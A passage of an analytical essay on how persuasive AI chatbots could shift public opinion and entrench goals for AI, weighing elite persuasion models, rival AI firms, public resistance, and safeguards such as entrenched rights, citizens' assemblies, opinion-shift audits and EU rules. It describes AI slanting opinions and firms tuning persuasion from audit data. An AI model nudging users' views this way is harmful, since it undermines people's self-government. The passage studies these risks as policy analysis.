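Two points is a large shift for a whole country. In the earlier example, one conversation with each of 5 per cent of voters moved the national average by 0.18 points. At that rate, a shift of two points would require about 56 per cent of voters to have such a conversation, with chatbots that all leaned the same way. A shift of 0.18 points could reverse an election result only if the losing side had about 49.7 per cent of the vote.

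A public can usually reverse a closely contested decision at the next election, but some decisions are hard to undo. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a commercial dispute over the width of railway track. Every mile of track that companies then built to the chosen width made it more expensive to switch. A close vote to let AI run a tax office or an army could be similarly hard to reverse once the people who used to do the work had gone.

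Opinion may also be close to the threshold because somebody has moved it there. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs majority support for each policy but does not know which policy it will want next. The elite can shift opinion at a cost, and large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones. Suppose a shift of x percentage points costs x². If 80 per cent of people supported the opposite policy, the elite would have to pay 900 to bring opinion to an even split, where it can choose either policy. If only 52 per cent supported the opposite policy, the cost would be just 4.

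The elite therefore benefits from keeping the public divided. Kunievsky proves that the elite will either leave opinion alone or move it towards an even split, and that cheaper persuasion, which AI may provide, speeds up this move. Policy in the model never goes against the majority, so government policy would match public opinion in a survey. Yet the elite can get whichever policy it prefers whenever persuasion is cheap enough. In this case, the people who use AI have the influence, and they could include an AI firm.

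### Rivals that may not cancel out

The effects of competing persuaders should roughly cancel out if the persuaders are equally strong, reach the same people and push in opposite directions. Election campaigns come closest to meeting these conditions. But as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note, a close election can go to whichever campaign shifts opinion most. AI out-persuaded even coached debaters in their experiments, so a campaign with a strong chatbot would have an advantage over one that relied on people.

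Competing influences are less likely to cancel out when the subject is AI itself. Opposing parties want different results, but rival AI firms all benefit from heavy use of AI and may all benefit from light regulation. Their models also tend to push people's posts in similar directions when editing them. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88 per cent of the language model services that businesses built into their own software in 2025. They worry that a few systems making the same mistakes will replace many human decision-makers who make different ones.

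However, similar models do not guarantee similar opinions. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno expect the outcome to depend on how similar the models' answers are, how much firms personalise them, how varied people's questions are and whether people act on the advice. Opinions could stay diverse if users distrust algorithms or ask very different questions.

Competition can also make goals harder to revise. Kunievsky adds a second elite with opposite aims, and the two take turns in power. An evenly divided public is now a risk to the elite in office, because its rival could win a majority at little cost. Suppose shifting opinion by x points still costs x², and the rival would pay up to 400 to get its own policy. It can then move opinion by at most 20 points, so it cannot win a majority when support for the present policy is above 70 per cent. Kunievsky calls such regions "semi-lock". Whether the elites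 push opinion into these regions or towards an even split depends on their costs and on where opinion starts.

### Public resistance

People can resist persuasion if they know to expect it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested warnings on 60 British policy issues, chosen because chatbots had been especially persuasive about them. Disclosing that a chatbot intended to persuade reduced its effect on every issue, by an estimated two points or more, while a simple label made little difference.

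People do not always resist opposing views. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants talked to one of three types of chatbot before discussing an issue with other people. Those whose chatbot took the opposing side changed their opinions the most.

Jedlička objects more broadly that accounts of gradual decline, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, describe feedback that worsens the decline but leave out feedback that would slow it. They treat the public as passive, although people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Psychologists have also described *reactance*, in which people who feel that a freedom is under threat try to restore it.

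Jedlička also doubts that the United States, China and the European Union will all follow one path, because they have different laws and institutions. The expectation of very powerful AI might even cause an upheaval that redirects AI's development before such AI exists. Jedlička calls this a *social singularity*.

The critique gives good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but it does not estimate how strong the resistance would be. Jedlička accepts that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect, and that the decline could proceed gradually for a long time before unrest interrupted it. Some of the same social forces could work in AI's favour. People whose jobs depend on AI may defend it, and in a study that Jedlička cites, children formed strong bonds with robots within days. Resistance can also change policy without giving the public control. For example, a riot might lead to a crackdown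 that few people wanted.

Resistance may also fade as people's sense of what is normal changes. Adults who remember school without AI tutors may object to children spending five hours a day with them, while their grandchildren may not. The public's wariness today is therefore good evidence that people can resist now, but weaker evidence that the next generation can.

### Anchors and their costs

In the high-street model, the residents' tolerance stopped drifting once an anchor pulled it back. A society could use several kinds of anchor for its goals for AI, but an anchor that keeps AI from changing those goals can also make it harder for the public to change them after reconsidering. Kulveit and colleagues expect direct limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because such limits sacrifice some of AI's benefits and give firms and countries a reason to evade them.

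*Entrenched rights* raise the threshold for change. In the bell-curve example, average support had to rise from 49 to just over 50 to win a simple majority. It would have to rise to about 61 to win two thirds of the vote. This higher threshold would protect the rules from a modest slant in chatbots, but people who had sincerely changed their minds would have to meet it too. The original US Constitution, for example, prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808 and barred any earlier amendment of that clause.

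Entrenching procedures is safer than entrenching policies. A constitution could protect regular elections, free debate and the power to withdraw AI from public offices, while leaving policies to ordinary votes. Courts would still have to interpret these protections, and judges' values can drift along with everyone else's. Chin and colleagues make a related case for slow international bodies and treaties, because slowness gives people time to check whether a new goal benefits them.

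*Citizens' assemblies* give a randomly chosen group time and evidence to reach a considered view. Ireland held one before its 2018 referendum on abortion. The assembly's 99 members heard evidence over several months and recommended changing the constitutional ban. The decision then went to the whole electorate, and about two thirds of voters chose to repeal the ban.

Sahoo would go further and give permanent assemblies binding power over AI that affects culture. Their membership would rotate, with guaranteed places for minority communities. Firms would need an assembly's approval before launching a new kind of product, such as an AI companion, so that members could judge it before it changed their tastes. This protection would come too late for products that people already use. Members would also bring whatever goals existing AI had given them.

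A small assembly is easier to lobby than an electorate, and whoever chooses its questions and experts can steer it without persuading anyone. Sahoo acknowledges the danger of capture by organised interests, and warns that asking what a community values may fix in place an identity its members still dispute. If a community chose more AI influence, Sahoo would respect that choice but keep the means to reverse it, and admits that this leaves a tension with no clean solution.

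*Panels of people with little exposure to AI* could help estimate the no-influence baseline if researchers compared their goals with everyone else's. But people who avoid AI differ from users in age and many other ways, and Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno question whether an AI-free baseline still exists, since AI already influences the people and culture around them. If AI had moved users' opinions by ten points and the panel's by six, the comparison would show only a four-point difference. The panel could still provide a useful warning. Giving it a veto would be riskier, because an unusual minority could hold everyone else to older goals, and lobbyists would need to win over only a few hundred people.

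*Audits of opinion shift* would test for influence directly. An auditor could repeat Hewitt and colleagues' experiment with questions about AI policy and publish any shift in opinion. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, raise a difficulty with such tools: the technology researchers use to measure culture now also acts on it. A firm could use its audit data to choose more persuasive replies, as the program in the UK experiments did with data from earlier conversations.

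An audit can also miss slow change. Sahoo proposes an index that tracks how much of culture people make and select themselves, how much of their social time they spend with other people, and how diverse AI's output is. A large enough fall in any part of the index within 12 months would trigger a review. If the trigger were a fall of more than five points, a decline of four points a year would never set it off, even though it would add up to 40 points in a decade. The index compares the diversity of AI's output with that of human culture, so AI's output could become more uniform and still pass if human culture did too. Sahoo says regulators may therefore have to reset the standard.

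European Union rules protect how people form opinions more than any particular opinion. The AI Act bans AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover a chatbot that tricks lonely users into handing over their savings, but probably not millions of truthful conversations that each slightly favour AI, since none of them deceives anyone or does much harm by itself.

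Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess the risks they pose to public debate and elections, give approved researchers access to data and offer users a feed that does not rely on profiling. Such a feed lets users partly avoid an algorithm's influence, but the experiment on X suggests that the algorithm may already have changed which accounts they follow. Because platforms assess their own risks, they can also define those risks narrowly.

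Stricter rules would have to specify which influences are harmful, and the officials who decided this would gain power over public debate. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using the state to protect culture makes society rely more on the state, which AI may also be changing. Direct democracy, by contrast, gives citizens more power over the state but leaves the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture.

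Requiring chatbots to disclose any instruction to persuade would avoid some of this danger, since no official would have to judge the opinions themselves. But it would not help when a slant came from the training data rather than an instruction.
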